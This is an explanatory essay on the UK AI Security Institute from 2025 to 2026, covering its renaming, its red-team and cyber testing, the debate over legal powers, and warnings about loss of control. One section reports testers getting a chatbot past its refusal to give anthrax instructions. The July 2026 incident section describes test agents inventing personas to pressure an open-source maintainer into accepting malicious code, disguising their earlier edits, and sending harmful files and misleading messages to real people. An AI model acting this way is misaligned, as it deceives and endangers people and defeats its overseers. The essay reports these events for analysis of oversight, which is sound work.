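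Critics mostly worried about Britain's standing. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's reputation on AI. In *What happened at the AI summit in Paris?*, Damian Collins, a former technology minister in a Conservative government, saw a debate between the United States and the European Union in which Britain was beginning to look irrelevant. He had some political reason to be hard on a Labour government. Still, fifteen months earlier Britain had persuaded the US, the EU and China to sign a single text, and in Paris it was one of two prominent countries that did not sign. The refusal had little practical effect because the statement was not binding.

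### From safety to security

Three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to study how people use AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

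In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also made clear that the institute's staff were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians. But loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. Kyle said the researchers wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and ten days later he wrote to the chair of the Commons technology committee that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people misusing them. The new name therefore suggests a narrower job than the institute had.

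The Ada Lovelace Institute researches the effects of data and AI on society. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", according to LBC. Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, said that security had been its focus from the start.

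Hogarth's description fits most of the earlier record, but the institute had also set out to test AI's effects on society, and the organisers at Bletchley had demonstrated a biased model. The department said the institute would no longer look at bias, while Kyle said nothing would change. Both statements can be true only if the institute had already been doing almost nothing about bias, and that would probably not have reassured Birtwistle.

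Ministers could reply that bias belongs with the regulators who already enforce equality law. That is sensible if those regulators can examine a frontier model properly, but few people had that skill, and the institute had spent more than a year hiring them. The institute did continue some research on society. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published the institute's study of how chatbots persuade people, which found that training a model to be persuasive about politics made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but also less accurate.

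AI Now, an American research institute critical of large technology companies, had a different objection. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own, so using them for these purposes could make a country less safe. This was a prediction about where the partnership would lead. Testers need advice from weapons experts to judge whether a model could help to build a weapon, and such a partnership can provide it without the armed forces adopting anything. The British institute's published work since then has mostly measured dangers, but any work for the military would probably be secret.

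Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported both the renaming and an agreement under which Anthropic would help transform public services. Kyle's department was now working with a company whose models its own institute tested. Computing, in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, saw the renaming and the Paris refusal as hints that Britain would rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth, as the US did. The government's decisions about legislation over the next two years gave that reading some support.

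### The institute in 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department. The institute moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are its directors. The autumn Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement gives no separate figure for the institute.

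By then its testers had a good record of getting past safeguards. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described four of them persuading a chatbot to give instructions for making weaponised anthrax after it had first refused. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The same team, led by the 25-year-old American Xander Davies, had recently broken through the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such attacks are useful if developers then fix the weaknesses, and at least one developer has. Before launching its model, it fixed several serious flaws found by the institute that could have helped someone to develop biological weapons.

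Cyberattacks became the institute's most prominent subject that spring. The institute found Anthropic's Mythos substantially more capable of attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. In April, techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that ministers had written to business leaders about the threat. One of the institute's tests is a simulated network that an attacker must work through in 32 steps, which The New York Times said would take a skilled person about 20 hours. A long test like this shows more about an agent's abilities than separate puzzles do, because the agent has to keep track of its progress and recover from its mistakes.

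More recently, the AI Security Institute tested how well GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could carry out cyberattacks. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Both models are Chinese, and this result weakens Matt Clifford's argument to MPs after Bletchley that Chinese and western AI companies lived in separate universes. It also limits what the institute can achieve by testing closed models. If the institute finds a closed model dangerous and the developer adds safeguards, a model with similar skills may be freely available about half a year later, and anyone who runs it can remove any safeguards it has. The warning is still valuable because it gives defenders those months to prepare.

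### The incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They soon found that an AI agent had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code outsiders can read and propose changes to. The institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. It then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, which had compared seven models on two simulated networks.

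The AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none.

Nine runs in 43, about one in five, is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left behind, so the runs influenced each other. The institute said that it could not tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

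In the worst case, the agent invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files and misleading messages to real people. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

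The institute was partly at fault. As usual in its cyber tests, it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake only partly explains what happened. The institute responded quickly once it noticed the activity, but by then up to three days had passed since it began on 25 July.

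Nobody yet knows whether the agents understood that their targets were real, and the institute's analysis has so far produced "a mixed picture". An agent that thought it was still in a simulation made a serious error about its surroundings, but one that knew the truth was willing to deceive people to finish a task, which is worse for anyone trying to predict what a model will do. The maintainer would have faced the same malicious code in either case. The institute did establish that no agent tried to break out of its secure environment.

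OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own around the same time, and Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were. This is unlikely in the institute's case, because the institute has no model to sell, it published its own mistakes, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, was kinder. He told Inside AI Policy that the institute was "a good group" and had drawn good lessons (*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The institute now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It has so far been the main investigator of its own failure, but it also plans an independent review by METR, an American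 organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Whether testing needs legal powers

Labour had promised before the 2024 election to make independent testing compulsory, but its ministers became vaguer in office. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and Feryal Clark, a technology minister, did not say yes or no. She said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, for example when a hospital or bank adopts one (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd made the same argument in the Lords that October.

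The approach has advantages. A medical regulator knows what a safe diagnosis looks like, and a tool for sorting post doesn't need the same rules as one that advises doctors. It works less well for the dangers the institute studies. In January 2026 a Labour peer reminded ministers that the institute had itself warned of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", as Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records. No hospital or bank regulator is responsible for preventing that. Rules for the point of use would also come too late for incidents like the one in July, when the agents did limited damage during testing, before any customer was involved. The AI Security Institute concluded that capable agents could cause harm while working inside a research setting.

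Campaigners at ControlAI want the institute to become a regulator. Their proposal would require frontier developers to hold licences and would ban certain capabilities, including models copying themselves without permission or improving themselves autonomously. This would give testers the power to stop a dangerous model, provided the government could define those capabilities precisely enough for a court.

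The case for legal powers became more pressing in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic was one of the first three companies to promise access in 2023 and had since been among the most cooperative, so if it could withhold a model, any other company could too.

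A law would not completely solve this. The leading developers are mostly American, and Britain could fine them or ban their products but could not easily inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. A company compelled to cooperate may also hand over only what the law requires, whereas the institute had obtained models with their filters off, well beyond ordinary access. But a law could fill other gaps in the voluntary system. The New York Times noted that the institute could not see how companies trained their models. Britain could require companies to disclose that, or at least to report serious incidents, without sending inspectors abroad.

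MPs were losing patience by then. In a letter of 4 September, published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She also raised a concern about Clifford, the organiser of the Bletchley summit, who had taken a global lobbying job. Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" by keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while calls for regulation grew.

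### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November the institute's two directors gave Burnham a much starker warning than its earlier progress reports. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) expressed concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AI companies already used their models to help build the next ones, and the directors thought full recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted their main conclusion, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They were firmer about present safety methods, seeing "no reliable evidence"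 that these would work on much more capable systems.

This is awkward for a body that mainly tests models shortly before release. If models improve each other inside a company, the most dangerous one may be in use there long before an outside tester sees it, and the company may never release it.

Burnham published the letter the next day and took it to the Liaison Committee, where Sunak had once played down the Bletchley summit. Burnham was more ambitious. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office listed four principles for it:

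- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

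Andrew Orlowski rejected the premise in spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), mocking a prime minister who wanted to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn’t exist". Nobody has shown such a system, and the July incident, which involved a failed attempt to plant malicious code, falls far short of one. But the directors were forecasting where current development leads, and a government that waits until such a system exists may have no way to stop it.

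Burnham's proposals are more open to criticism on the means. His third principle would require developers to give outsiders access, yet he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. He announced no legal power to test a model. After a cyberattack on the work and pensions department that Burnham believed AI had assisted, he promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but he announced no such deadline for AI developers whose own models carry out an attack.
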